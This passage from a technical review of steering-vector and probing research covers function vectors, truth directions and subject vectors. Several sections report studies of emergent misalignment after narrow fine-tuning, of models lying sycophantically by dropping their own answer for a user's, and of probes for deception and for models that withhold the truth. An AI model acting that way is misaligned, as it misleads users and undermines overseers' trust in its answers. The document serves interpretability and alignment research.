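A vector can also be too precise and work only with the wording it came from. Todd and colleagues tried 20 other formats for the worked examples, and accuracy on prompts without examples averaged 40% but varied widely. The vectors also worked in ordinary sentences. GPT-J almost never completed "When I think of the word 'x', it usually means" with the antonym of x, but it did so 68% of the time with the antonym vector added.

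*Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, April 2026) reports a much larger test, covering 12 tasks with eight wordings each and six models with 7 to 9 billion weights. Nadaf built each vector from one wording of a task and tested it on a different one, for a total of 4,032 combinations. Nadaf also calls these function vectors, but each is the mean difference between the residual stream on prompts with correct examples and on prompts with incorrect ones.

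Accuracy fell surprisingly little when the wording changed. In Llama 3.1 8B, it fell from 67% to 63% for capitals and from 89% to 79% for the past tense, and stayed at 74% for antonyms. The largest drop was in English-to-Spanish translation, from 83% to 66%. It made no difference whether the two wordings shared a style, such as a question or a formula.

These results probably make the vectors look better than they are. Nadaf reports the highest accuracy found across all layers and steering strengths. More importantly, every wording of the prompt specifies the task even without the vector, as in "The capital of {X} is". Steering still raised accuracy by 25 to 41 points on average, depending on the model, but the prompts may partly explain why the vectors work across different wordings. Todd and colleagues' antonym sentences are a harder test, since most give no hint that an antonym is wanted.

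The angle between two wordings' vectors barely helped predict transfer. After accounting for the task, Nadaf found that the vectors' cosine similarity explained at most 1.1 percentage points more of the variation in accuracy. This fits Braun's finding that nearly perpendicular vectors can steer towards the same behaviour about equally well.

Nadaf also argues that the vectors encode instructions rather than answers. In Llama, they worked best at layers 2 to 8, which leaves over 20 layers to compute an answer. Passing the vectors for plurals and past tense through the unembedding matrix gave nonsense tokens, even where steering accuracy was above 90%. Nadaf then used the logit lens, which applies the unembedding matrix to each layer's activations. For capitals in the Llama base model, the right answer was among the ten most likely tokens at most 5.6% of the time, although steering accuracy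 reached 88% with the best wording. Scoring differences may explain some of this gap, because the lens covers only the next token, while a steered answer counted as correct if it appeared anywhere in a five-token continuation.

To locate the effect, Nadaf steered one run with the vector from the matching wording and another with a vector from a different wording, then copied the residual stream between the runs one layer at a time to measure how much accuracy each layer could restore. For plurals, the past tense and giving a word's first letter, a single layer restored all the lost accuracy in most of the models. For reversing a word and flipping the sentiment of a sentence, no layer restored any accuracy in any model tested. Nadaf concludes that these hard tasks have no localised computation to recover.

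That conclusion is hard to accept, because steering worked very well on some tasks where no layer restored any accuracy. In Google's instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B, two such tasks were capitals, where steering was 98% accurate, and English-to-Spanish translation, where it was about 91% accurate. The effect may be spread over several layers, so that copying one is not enough, or the method may fail to detect it. Either way, failing to find one decisive layer does not mean that the vector fails.

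### Narrow data with broad effects

Todd and colleagues built an English to French vector from single words and their translations. It sometimes made GPT-J give the right French word and then continue the sentence in French, which the examples didn't require. Pairs of single words fit both the task of translating one word and the task of switching languages.

A vector built from a single example can have a wide effect. Instead of averaging, researchers can use gradient descent to find a vector that makes a chosen reply more or less likely on one prompt. Unlike a question-specific vector, this vector is then added to other prompts. One such experiment used Gemma 2 2B, a small chat model. If a researcher writes the start of the model's answer and claims that Albert Einstein is best known as a musician, the model tends to continue with "Just kidding!" and then correct the claim.

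Vectors optimised on one example to suppress this recovery removed "Just kidding!" and similar phrases from all the model's replies, but the model still switched to correct information, without warning, instead of continuing the false story. The vectors therefore worked across many prompts but had a narrow effect on behaviour, removing only the announcement of the correction.

To test how unusual these abrupt switches were, the researchers gave the base model (the version without chat training) some ordinary factual replies as context and measured the probability it assigned to each continuation. Replies that kept up the false story were by far the least probable. Replies that switched abruptly to the truth were much closer in probability to ordinary factual ones, and some steered replies were even more probable. Removing one phrase may therefore have been a much smaller change for the model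 than making it keep up a false story.

Fine-tuning, which changes a model's weights through further training, provides a more dramatic case. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Edward Turner, Soligo and colleagues study models that become harmful across many subjects after fine-tuning on narrowly harmful data. (He is not the Turner of the "Love" minus "Hate" vector.) Experts surveyed before the effect became public had not expected it.

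Some of this fine-tuning is closely related to steering. In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues produced the effect with rank-1 adapters in nine layers of a 14-billion-weight Qwen model. A rank-1 adapter leaves a weight matrix $W$ as it is and adds the product of two trained vectors, $b$ and $a$:

$$W'x = Wx + (a\cdot x)\,b$$

The adapter always adds the same direction, $b$, and the input $x$ determines only how much of it is added. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), a single adapter of this kind is enough.

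The model also becomes harmful on subjects outside its training data. One proposed explanation is that a general change is easier to learn. To misbehave on only one subject, a model has to recognise that subject as well as misbehave, whereas a general change requires only the misbehaviour. If the training data never penalises harmful answers on other subjects, nothing pushes training towards the narrower change.

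Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for the narrower solution by varying the learning schedule. They found no strong run that fitted the training data equally well and did clearly less damage elsewhere. This fits the explanation, but a failed search over schedules can't rule out a narrow solution. They also found that the damage was uneven, and that activations recorded before fine-tuning could predict how well the model would behave on particular questions afterwards. How far the effects of narrow training spread therefore depends partly on how the model already represents the questions.

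The size of the effect is in dispute. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also reports misalignment from narrow data, which a few good examples at first seemed to remove almost immediately. Most of this quick recovery depended on differences in response length. With lengths equalised, the models repeatedly became misaligned and then realigned. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* describes the cause of the broad effect as still contested, and cites evidence that measured misalignment changes substantially with the judge and threshold used to score the same answers.

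A fixed steering vector has even less chance of being selective than a rank-1 adapter, because it lacks the factor $a\cdot x$.

### Tests close to the target

Researchers can easily miss side effects if they test only unrelated abilities, such as arithmetic. Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, tested abilities much closer to the one they were changing. They wanted models to rely on the prompt when it contradicts what the models learned in training. For example, if the prompt states that Duke won the 1994 college basketball championship, the model should answer "Duke", even though Arkansas won.

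The vectors were built from 256 examples with five methods, including the mean difference, and tested on four models with up to 8 billion weights. Accuracy on the target questions rose by 8 to 27 percentage points. To preserve the models' stored knowledge, the training data also included questions without any accompanying text, paired with the memorized answer. This seems to have worked, since accuracy on such questions changed by no more than 7 points in any model.

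When Goyal and Daumé put an irrelevant sentence before the question, such as one about the winner in 1996, the steered models were 10 to 25 points less accurate than the unsteered ones. Steering with the mean difference lowered accuracy from 46% to 25% in Llama 3.1 8B and from 25% to 4% in Qwen 2.5 7B. The training data had never included irrelevant text, so it did not distinguish using text that answers the question from using any text present.

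In *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, Yuan and Vlachos (2026) tested a vector meant to repair a gap in logical reasoning. Llama 3.2 1B, a small chat model, accepted nearly every inference they gave it. It correctly accepted that if Alice is a friend of Bob, then Bob is a friend of Alice, but it also accepted that if Alice is married to Bob, then Alice is married to Alice. They built the vector from the mean difference between cases the model got right and cases it got wrong, and added it at layer 13 of 16. On the rules where the model had always failed, accuracy rose to 100%.

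Adding the same vector cut the model's accuracy from 99.6% to 40.4% on 500 questions that used rules it already handled, because it now called 298 valid inferences contradictions. Right and wrong answers in the training data corresponded almost perfectly to the two labels, "entailment" and "contradiction", so the vector had captured a preference for one label over the other instead of a rule of logic.

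Two further experiments support this diagnosis. On three other reasoning benchmarks, adding a constant to the logit of the wanted label gave exactly the same accuracy as adding the vector. When Yuan and Vlachos added the vector only while the model wrote out its reasoning, accuracy did not improve. Adding it only at the final label produced the full 100%.

The paper's evidence on steering strength is less clear. The text states that no strength repairs the failing rules without destroying the working ones, but the table shows perfect accuracy on the combined set of rules at strengths from 0.25 to 1. Accuracy collapses only at 1.5, the strength used in the main test. If the table is right, a lower strength would have avoided much of the damage, although the vector would still be a preference for a label.

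The amount and variety of training data are therefore poor predictors of how far a vector's effect will reach. The distinctions missing from the examples are a better guide. Examples without irrelevant text didn't establish when the model should trust a prompt, and examples in which success coincided with a label didn't establish whether it should reason or just change its answer. More data of the same kind would not have fixed either problem, but a few well-chosen counterexamples might have. Similarly, a vector built from biology questions may capture something common to all true statements, or only something about how those questions were written. These possibilities can't be distinguished from the training set alone, so researchers have to test the vector on neighbouring subjects before calling it narrow.

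## Do domain-specific truth directions steer better than a general one?

Researchers have searched for a direction shared across subjects most persistently for truth, and they disagree about what they have found. A truth direction is a direction in activation space that separates a model's activations for true statements from those for false ones. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark reported in *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) that truth directions carry over to new topics and sentence structures. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) described a two-dimensional subspace that separates true from false in both affirmative and negated sentences. But Levinstein and Herrmann found that some earlier truth classifiers failed on negated sentences, and Orgad and colleagues, among others, concluded that models encode several distinct notions of truth.

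Some of this disagreement comes from the choice of layer, according to *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026). They trained probes on simple statements such as "The city of Paris is in France", using Llama 3.1 8B, and scored them by AUROC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. The probes were almost perfect from layer 4 onwards. But on negated statements such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", the probes from layers 4 to 10 scored close to 0, so they ranked nearly every false statement above the true ones. This would happen if the early layers represented only whether a city and a country belong together. By the middle layers, the probes worked on negated statements too.

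At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, Poulis and colleagues found that a direction that reverses when a statement is negated and one that does not each explain about a third of the truth-related variance. At layer 7, the shares are about 38% and 10%. They therefore regard the two-dimensional subspace as a passing stage in the model's processing. For arithmetic and for statements that require counting how many cities on a list are in Germany, truth became readable only after the middle layers. A comparison at a single layer may therefore include a kind of statement whose truth the model has not yet computed.

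### General, specific and everything between

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, argue that both sides can be right. They propose that a model has some truth directions that work in every domain, some that work in only one, and others that work in several. To test this, they collected true and false statements of five kinds:

- definitional ("A triangle has three sides")
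- empirical ("Water boils at 100°C at sea level")
- logical ("If A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C")
- fictional ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor")
- ethical ("I told the jury the correct information")

The ethical set has 4,000 examples, adapted from an existing dataset. The other sets have about 1,200 each, written by Google's Gemini 3 Pro and filtered by hand.

They also built two datasets of lies. The first covers sycophantic lying, in which a model tells users what they want to hear. They asked a model a science question, recorded its answer, then asked again on behalf of a user who claimed expertise and favoured a particular answer. They counted it as a lie if the model abandoned its own answer for the user's. In the second, the expectation-inverted dataset, the prompt asks the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, so true statements count as lies because the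 user expects false ones.

The main model was Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. The researchers averaged its layer 33 activations over the answer tokens and trained a logistic regression probe, which learns one weight per coordinate and predicts the label from the weighted sum. Probes had an AUROC above 0.95 within their own domain. Those trained on any of the five kinds of truth also worked well on the other four, but reached only about 0.55 on the two datasets of lies. The probe trained on expectation-inverted lying scored about 0.28 on ordinary statements, so it tended to mark the true ones as lies.

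A single probe trained on all the domains did well on each of them, including both kinds of lying. Ying and colleagues conclude that a general direction exists and that training on one domain fails to find it. This is a fair objection to treating failed transfer as proof that domains have separate truth directions. But a single probe can also succeed when the domains have nothing in common. If one domain represented truth only in the first coordinate and another only in the second, the direction (1, 1) would separate true from false in both, as long as the other coordinate varied little. "General" in this sense means that one direction works for all the domains in its training data. Ying and colleagues warn that even a broadly trained detector may miss new kinds of deception.

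Some of the separation between sycophancy and the other domains seems to come from the training that turns a base model into a chat model. Probes trained on the definitional, empirical, logical and fictional statements reached an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lying in the base versions of Llama 70B and 8B, but only 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions. In two Qwen models, the gap appeared only when the researchers penalised large probe weights more heavily. They suggest that this shift in geometry may explain why chat models are more sycophantic, but it could accompany the change in behaviour without causing it.

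Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, disputes how separate sycophancy is from factual lying. In Gemma 2 2B, mean-difference probes restricted to a subspace shared by the two transferred from one to the other with an AUROC of 0.83. However, Pandey uses a different contrast from Ying and colleagues, who compare a model that gives up its answer with one that keeps it. Pandey records activations before the model answers, and subtracts those on prompts where the user's opinion is correct from those on prompts where it is wrong. This is close to a contrast between true and false statements, so good transfer is unsurprising.

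Pandey's results on attention heads give more evidence about location. Across twelve models, a median of 67% of the heads that responded most to sycophancy prompts were also among those that responded most to false statements. When the model agreed or disagreed with opinions that have no right answer, many of the same heads were active, but they wrote in a direction nearly perpendicular to the one for factual errors. Todd and colleagues' function vectors likewise showed that one set of heads can produce separate directions for different tasks.

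### Two ways to measure an angle

If truth directions from different tasks are almost perpendicular, it is tempting to infer that the model represents truth separately for each task. Ying and colleagues show why this inference is weak. The probe for definitional truth reads empirical truth with an AUROC of 0.99, although the ordinary cosine between the two probes is near zero. They therefore compare probes $w_A$ and $w_B$ with a cosine that takes into account how the activations vary:

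$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A,w_B)=\frac{w_A^\top\Sigma\,w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top\Sigma\,w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top\Sigma\,w_B}}$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the test data, which records how much each coordinate varies and which coordinates vary together. The result is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test examples. It predicted almost perfectly how well a probe would transfer ($R^2 = 0.98$), while the ordinary cosine did much worse ($R^2 = 0.56$).

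The ordinary and weighted cosines of two probes can differ greatly. If the activations have a variance of 100 in the first coordinate and 0.01 in the second, the probes (1, 10) and (1, −10) have an ordinary cosine of −0.98 but a weighted cosine of +0.98. The activations hardly vary in the second coordinate, so the large weights there make almost no difference to the scores. The variance of real activations is similarly uneven. Activations in the 70B model have 8,192 coordinates, but Ying and colleagues estimate that their data has fewer than 100 effective dimensions.

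The near-perfect prediction is not very surprising, because the probe trained on the test domain already separates true from false statements there almost perfectly, and any probe with closely correlated scores must also do well. The more useful result is that ordinary cosine similarity can make two probes look unrelated even when they measure the same thing.

Unlike probing, steering adds the whole vector to the activation, including coordinates that barely vary in the data. The two probes in the example give nearly the same scores, but adding them would push the activation in nearly opposite directions. Probes that classify statements almost identically may therefore have very different effects when used for steering.

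### Pulling the directions apart

Training a probe on fiction alone doesn't produce a direction specific to fiction, because the probe uses whatever separates the examples, including anything that fiction shares with other domains. To isolate specific directions, Ying and colleagues first remove the shared ones. They train a probe on all the domains together, scale its direction $v$ to length one, and subtract each activation's component along it:

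$$h' = h-(v\cdot h)\,v$$

No probe can now use $v$. They train another probe on the altered activations, remove its direction as well, and repeat. This first stage gives a series of general directions, each perpendicular to the ones before. In the second stage, they start from the resulting activations and repeat the process for one domain at a time. In the full version, they also remove directions shared by smaller groups of domains before moving to single domains. The paper's text and figures give different counts of the directions removed for each group.

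The first general direction's accuracy ranged from 85% on the logical examples to 100% on the insider-trading examples. The next four also did well across domains, so there are several directions even at the general end of the spectrum. The specific directions were accurate in their own domain and mostly close to chance elsewhere.

In a second removal experiment, the researchers used a method called LEACE to erase everything that a linear probe could use to detect one kind of truth, then retrained the probes for the others. The retrained probes still worked perfectly on their own domains and continued to work on some others, but they failed on several where they had worked before, so the erased directions must have been shared by some domains and not others. A model fitted to all these results gave the most weight to directions shared by three to six domains, rather than to universal or domain-specific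 ones.

Ying and colleagues' fiction direction is what a probe can still find after they have removed everything they could identify as shared with other domains. A narrow steering vector for fiction would normally be the full mean difference in activations between true and false statements about fiction, including whatever is shared with other domains. If the remaining direction steers a model, the model must be sensitive to something beyond the general directions, but the result doesn't tell us how well an ordinary domain vector would work.

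### The steering experiment

For steering, Ying and colleagues used the smaller Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and 1,024 questions from SimpleQA Verified, a set of short factual questions with checked answers. They paired each correct answer $a^+$ with a wrong answer $a^-$ of the same type, taken from another question. If the answer was a person's name, for example, the distractor was another person's name. They then measured

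$$\text{diff}(q)=\log P(a^+\mid q)-\log P(a^-\mid q)$$

with and without steering.

They ran the removal procedure on their own datasets and on factual datasets from earlier papers, which gave 14 specific directions and one general direction. At layer 15, they added each direction, multiplied by −2, to the MLP's output bias. This adds the same vector to the residual stream at every token position, as ordinary steering does.

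On average, the specific directions raised the difference by 0.05, while the general direction lowered it by 0.07. With natural logarithms, these figures correspond to about 5% higher and 7% lower odds of the correct answer over the distractor. Most of the specific directions helped, but the one for sycophancy lowered the difference more than the general direction did.

Steering had the largest effects on questions where the model already gave the correct answer a much higher probability than the distractor. In the most confident tenth of the questions, the specific directions raised the difference by about 0.10 and the general one lowered it by about 0.11. The effects were minimal in the least confident tenth, which included the questions where the model gave the distractor the higher probability. Steering along the specific directions therefore reinforced answers the model already favoured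 and did little to correct its mistakes. The specific directions made the distractor less likely and left the probability of the correct answer almost unchanged. The general direction made both answers more likely, but increased the distractor's probability more.

The researchers conclude that universal directions may be good enough for monitoring a model, but reliable steering seems to need domain-specific ones. They rightly call the effects modest. A 5% change in odds would rarely alter an answer, and the distractors were borrowed from other questions and were usually easy to reject. They report only one steering strength and describe no comparison with random directions, which would show how much steering by the same amount in an arbitrary direction changes these probabilities.

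The choice of test questions matters even more. SimpleQA contains factual questions, and many of the specific directions came from datasets of factual statements, while the general direction also had to cover sycophancy. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that this probably explains the asymmetry. The ranking might be quite different on a test of sycophancy or logic. To show that specific directions generally steer better, researchers would have to steer each domain with its own direction, the other domains' directions and the general one.

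### Why a good probe can be a bad steering vector

Both kinds of direction in this experiment came from probes, and there is a separate reason to doubt that probe directions make good steering vectors. The direction that best separates true from false can differ from the one that best steers the model. A probe works best when it gives little weight to coordinates that vary a lot for unrelated reasons, even if truth affects them strongly. A steering vector has to move the activation in a way that later layers treat as a change from false to true.

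Suppose that activations have two coordinates and that the mean difference between true and false statements is $\Delta\mu = (2, 1)$. Within each class, topic and wording spread the activations with a variance of 4 in the first coordinate and 1 in the second. The within-class covariance is then

$$\Sigma_W=\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The direction that best separates the classes is the Fisher discriminant, which divides out this spread:

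$$\Sigma_W^{-1}\Delta\mu=\left(\tfrac{2}{4},\tfrac{1}{1}\right)=(0.5,\,1)$$

Truth affects the first coordinate twice as much as the second, but the best probe gives the first only half as much weight as the second because the first is noisier. The class averages are 1.21 standard deviations apart along the mean difference and 1.41 apart along the Fisher discriminant. If both classes are normally distributed with the same spread, using the Fisher discriminant instead of the mean difference raises the AUROC from 0.80 to 0.84.

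The cosine between (0.5, 1) and (2, 1) is 0.8, so a push of length 1 along the best probe moves the activation only 0.8 along the mean difference and 0.6 perpendicular to it. The loss is small in this example, but in thousands of dimensions the probe can point much further away from the mean difference.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested a whole range of directions between these two:

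$$w_\lambda\propto(\Sigma_W+\lambda I)^{-1}\Delta\mu$$

Adding $\lambda$ to every variance makes the unequal spread matter less. At $\lambda = 0$, the formula gives the Fisher discriminant if the covariance matrix has an inverse, and as $\lambda$ grows, the direction approaches the mean difference. In the example, setting $\lambda$ to 2.5, the average of the two variances, gives roughly (0.31, 0.29), which has a cosine of 0.96 to the mean difference. Sadeghi and Becker call this average variance $\tau$ and measure $\lambda$ in multiples of it to compare models whose activations differ greatly in size. With fewer examples than dimensions, their covariance matrix has no inverse, which is another reason to add $\lambda$.

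A comparison at equal steering strength could favour a direction just because it disturbs the model more. They therefore compared all directions at the same side effect, measured on a set $N$ of 200 neutral sentences from Wikipedia:

$$K=\frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{x\in N}\mathrm{KL}\big(p_0(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,p_T(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the next-token probabilities with steering ($p_T$) depart from those without it ($p_0$). For each model and concept, the researchers recorded the divergence $K$ produced by fairly weak steering along the mean difference, then set the strength of every other direction to produce the same $K$. A direction that disturbs neutral text less can therefore be applied more strongly.

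The experiments used three chat models with 8 to 12 billion weights and two main concepts, truthfulness and sentiment. A third concept, questions a model can't answer, was used mainly in an experiment on getting models to abstain. Steering for truthfulness should widen the gap between the true answer and the most likely false one on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions.

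Probing worked best near $\lambda = \tau$ for both concepts, with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 at the mean difference. The best steering directions were all closer to the mean difference, with $\lambda$ between $10\tau$ and $316\tau$. For truthfulness, the direction at $\lambda = \tau$ had only 21% to 64% of the mean difference's steering effect. In Gemma 3 12B, the mean difference for truthfulness was a very poor probe, with an AUROC of 0.60, but it steered better than the direction that was a nearly perfect probe.

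The researchers repeated the test at ten depths in each model, covering 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. In 59 of them, the best steering directions lay further towards the mean difference than the best probes did. The exception was truthfulness at layer 4 of Llama, where the mean difference didn't steer at all. In 55 of the 59 cases, the two sets of best directions didn't overlap, although the rule allowed some overlap.

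A simple calculation explains most of this. It assumes that the model responds only to the part of the push that lies along the mean difference, so a direction's effect should depend on its cosine with the mean difference multiplied by the strongest push the side-effect budget allows. At the probe end of the range, the cosines were 0.25 to 0.46, and the budget allowed a push only 1.3 to 1.5 times as strong. The calculation predicted where the best steering directions lay in all six combinations of model and concept at the main layer, but it underestimated some of the effects, especially in Gemma.

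The plain mean difference may not always be the best choice. For sentiment, an intermediate direction steered 27% to 56% more strongly. This gain disappeared in two of the three models when the researchers used the same kind of text for probing and steering, so it may have come largely from the mismatch between the texts. Even after that change, the directions that worked well as probes differed from those that steered well. The budget covers only the next token of neutral sentences, so two directions with equal $K$ could still do different amounts of damage on actual tasks.

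### When mean differences lose

Earlier studies than Sadeghi and Becker's had also found that good probes can steer badly. Li and colleagues compared the directions in 2023 while trying to make a model more truthful, and the mean difference steered clearly better than logistic regression. Marks and Tegmark also found that the mean difference had the larger causal effect. Bajwa and Poesio repeated the comparison on Llama 3.1 8B for three behaviours in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026). For deception and awareness that a situation is high-stakes, logistic regression was better for detection and the mean difference was better for steering, but the pattern reversed for sycophancy.

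Bajwa and Poesio attribute the reversal on sycophancy, where the mean difference loses its usual advantage, partly to their data. In each example, a user states a belief and the reply either agrees with a false belief or gives the true answer. In 29% of the honest examples, the user is right and the reply agrees, so a direction that represents only agreement won't work as a sycophancy detector. A plain average may handle this structure differently from a trained classifier. Sycophancy is also the domain that distinguishes Ying and colleagues' general direction from most of their specific ones.

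The two studies also equalise strength differently. Bajwa and Poesio scale each vector so that it moves the average activation without the behaviour to the average activation with it. A push along any direction other than the mean difference can close only the part of the gap that lies along that direction. In the two-coordinate example, the push would have a length of 2.24 along the mean difference but only 1.79 along the probe direction. This rule therefore gives other directions a weaker push, whereas Sadeghi and Becker's budget allows them a stronger one. This choice may partly explain the advantage of the mean difference for deception and high stakes, but it makes the reversal for sycophancy more impressive.

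A direction can also be readable without influencing the output. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, a 2026 paper on models that answer truthfully in some contexts and not in others, a linear probe recovered the truth perfectly, but small doses of steering along its direction had no effect. One version of the model gave no truthful answers in 1,000 trials at any dose. It also gave none without steering, so the test could only have detected an increase. Stronger steering might have worked.

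### Is the general direction too general, or just a probe?

Ying and colleagues trained probes to find both the general direction and the specific ones, using the same procedure. The use of a probe therefore can't by itself explain why the general direction steered worse. If the specific directions had been mean differences instead, Sadeghi and Becker's result could have explained the whole gap.

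But a probe trained on pooled domains can point away from the mean difference even when the probe for each domain does not. Suppose that two domains represent truth in the same way, with a mean difference of (2, 1) in each, and that activations within each class and domain have a variance of 1 in both coordinates. A Fisher probe trained on either domain alone then points along (2, 1), the same as the mean difference. Suppose also that the domains differ in subject, such as fictional characters and chemistry, and that this puts their centres about 3.5 apart along the first coordinate. Pooling them adds 3 to the variance of the first coordinate within each class. The pooled covariance is then the matrix from the earlier example, with 4 and 1 on its diagonal, and the best pooled probe is (0.5, 1).

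The general probe now has a cosine of 0.8 to the direction of truth in both domains, while each specific probe has a cosine of 1. The specific directions would steer better, even though the model represents truth the same way in both domains. The pooled mean difference would still be (2, 1), provided each domain has equal numbers of true and false statements. A broad direction can therefore steer worse than narrow ones because of how a probe fits varied data. Researchers could avoid this problem by centring each domain before training the probe.

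The specific directions also have a disadvantage. Removing the general directions makes them perpendicular to whatever the domains share, so they can't point along their domain's full mean difference if part of it is shared. In the example, removing the general probe's direction from either domain would leave only the part of (2, 1) perpendicular to that direction. It is hard to know in advance which disadvantage is larger in a real model. The Fisher example is also harder to apply to Ying and colleagues' experiment because they used logistic regression. With more dimensions than examples and little penalty on large weights, logistic regression tends towards the direction that leaves the widest margin between the classes, and Sadeghi and Becker explicitly limit their results to the Fisher family.

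A tilt also doesn't explain why Ying and colleagues' general direction made the correct answer relatively less likely. At the main layer, Sadeghi and Becker's best probes steered truthfulness weakly, but still the right way. Something in the general direction must have worked against factual accuracy, and the obvious candidate is sycophancy, since the sycophancy direction did even more harm. If so, sycophancy was the problem, not breadth. A direction trained on definitional, empirical and fictional truth together would also be broad, but it might steer factual questions well.

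Ying and colleagues suggest another explanation, which is that the general direction may be a superposition of specific directions and only the specific ones influence the output. This can't be true of the specific directions they tested, because their procedure makes each one perpendicular to the general direction, and any sum of those directions would also be perpendicular to it. The explanation could still hold for other specific directions, such as those found without first removing the shared directions, but the experiment didn't test them.

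A fairer comparison would use mean differences for both narrow and broad vectors, compute the broad one with and without sycophancy, and hold every vector to the same limit on side effects. The broad mean difference might still steer worse, because if the domains' directions differ widely, it would match each of them poorly. Researchers could also add a vector found by direct optimisation, as *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026) does to test whether steering fails because the direction was badly constructed or because adding any single vector is too limited. If the optimised general vector worked and the general probe didn't, the probe's failure would be due to how its direction was constructed.

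In one 8-billion-parameter model, most of the directions left after removing the shared ones slightly strengthened correct factual answers, while a general probe that also covered sycophancy slightly weakened them. This is good evidence that a direction's accuracy as a probe poorly predicts how well it steers, but weak evidence that broad directions steer worse because they are broad.

### Kinds of truth are not subjects

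The five domains also don't match well with what people usually mean by areas of knowledge. Ying and colleagues' empirical set covers biology, geography and physics, with facts such as the number of human chromosomes, the capital of France and the force that keeps planets in orbit. A fact about Frodo belongs to another domain because it is true only in a story. A separate direction for fictional truth could show that the model distinguishes truth in a story from truth about the world, but not whether it stores its knowledge of biology apart from that of geography.

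Some of the datasets added for the steering experiment are closer to ordinary subjects, and one of the directions that worked best came from statements about chemical elements. But the test questions were not specifically about chemistry, and many had answers such as people's names. A direction that raises the model's confidence in those answers can't be acting only on stored facts about elements.

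## Does a vector fitted to each question beat one for a whole domain?

Roh, Cho and Kim (2026), in *Embracing Anisotropy*, built a separate steering vector for each of the 57 subjects in MMLU, a widely used set of multiple-choice exam questions, and tested each vector on other questions from the same subject. The subjects, which include high school biology, formal logic and professional law, are closer to ordinary areas of knowledge than the kinds of truth that Ying and colleagues compared.

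The experiment used 100 questions per subject, 50 to build the vector and 50 to test it. For the first 50, Gemma 2 2B's activations were averaged over all the tokens in each prompt. The vector is the average for the questions the model answered correctly minus the average for those it answered wrongly.

Most mean differences compare two answers to the same question. Here the two groups contain different questions, so the vector also picks up other differences between the questions the model gets right and those it gets wrong. If the model does well on genetics and badly on ecology, the biology vector will point partly from ecology towards genetics. Without steering, the model got about 57% of the test questions right. If it did about as well on the half used to build the vectors, each average typically covers only 20 to 30 questions, so chance differences between the groups won't fully cancel.

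Adding the whole vector raised accuracy by an average of 1.51 percentage points, while adding only part of it raised accuracy by 3.09 points. To choose the part, Roh and colleagues ranked the activation's 2,304 coordinates by their average size on the subject's questions, kept between 100 and 500 of the largest, and set the rest to zero. The partial vector did better than the whole one in 34 subjects, worse in 5 and equally well in 18.

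Both methods use the same subject-specific vector, so comparing them tests how much of a domain vector to add, not whether narrow vectors beat broad ones. Roh and colleagues did not try the biology vector on law questions or build one vector from all 57 subjects, so the gains may have little to do with the vectors being specific to a subject.

The choice of coordinates seems partly specific to the subject. When the researchers set a subject's fifth-ranked coordinate to zero at every layer, accuracy fell by 3.37 points, compared with 1.89 points when they used the fifth-ranked coordinate from another subject chosen at random. But high school biology and high school mathematics had the same top-ranked coordinate, which responded strongly to "biology" in one set of prompts and to "mathematics" in the other.

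### The best of fifty settings

For each subject, Roh and colleagues tried ten steering strengths, from 0.1 to 1. For the partial vector, they tried each strength with five different numbers of coordinates, giving 50 settings compared with 10 for the whole vector. They reported each method's best accuracy in each subject and described no separate set of questions for choosing the setting.

This can produce an apparent gain even when the vector doesn't help. With 50 test questions, each answer is worth 2 points. If a useless vector changes one answer at each setting, and is equally likely to correct it or make it wrong, its average effect is zero. But the best of ten independent settings will show a 2-point gain with probability $1-(1/2)^{10}$, or more than 99.9%. That is larger than the whole vector's reported gain. Real settings are not independent, since strengths of 0.3 and 0.4 will mostly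 change the same answers, so the inflation is probably smaller. It could still account for much of a gain of 1.5 or 3 points.

The partial vector benefits more because it has five times as many settings to choose from. In a further analysis, Roh and colleagues used the same number of coordinates for every subject. The average gain was 2.07 points with 500 coordinates and 1.47 with 100, and the gain with 100 was slightly below the whole vector's. About two-thirds of the partial vector's lead therefore came from choosing the number of coordinates separately for each subject. The remaining lead probably depends on choosing the best strength for each subject.

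Results for single subjects are even weaker. If one method is right and the other wrong on a tenth of the questions, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is $\sqrt{0.1/50}$, or about 4.5 points, for a subject with 50 questions, and 0.6 points over all 57 subjects. On high school biology, the partial vector gained 6 points and the whole vector gained nothing, but a gap of that size could easily be chance.

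The partial vector also led by about 1 to 2 points on average in four other models with 1 to 9 billion weights. This makes a fluke less likely, but it doesn't remove the bias, because an advantage from having more settings to choose from would recur in every model.

### Vectors built from the answer

In *Fusion Steering*, Chang and Yasin (2025) computed new vectors for every question. They ran Gemma 2 2B on 500 questions from SimpleQA, the set of short factual questions from which SimpleQA Verified derives. They kept the 260 questions whose answers a second model graded as incorrect.

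For each of these questions, they gave the model the correct answer and had it write an explanation. They then ran the model on the question, correct answer and explanation together, and averaged the activations at each layer $l$ over the answer and explanation tokens to get a reference vector $h_l$.

Next they ran the model on the question alone. If $\mu_l$ is the average activation at layer $l$ in this run, the shift towards the reference is $\gamma(h_l-\mu_l)$, where $\gamma$ sets its size. They added the shift to the activation $a$ at every token and blended the result with the original activation, using a weight $\alpha$ between 0 and 1:

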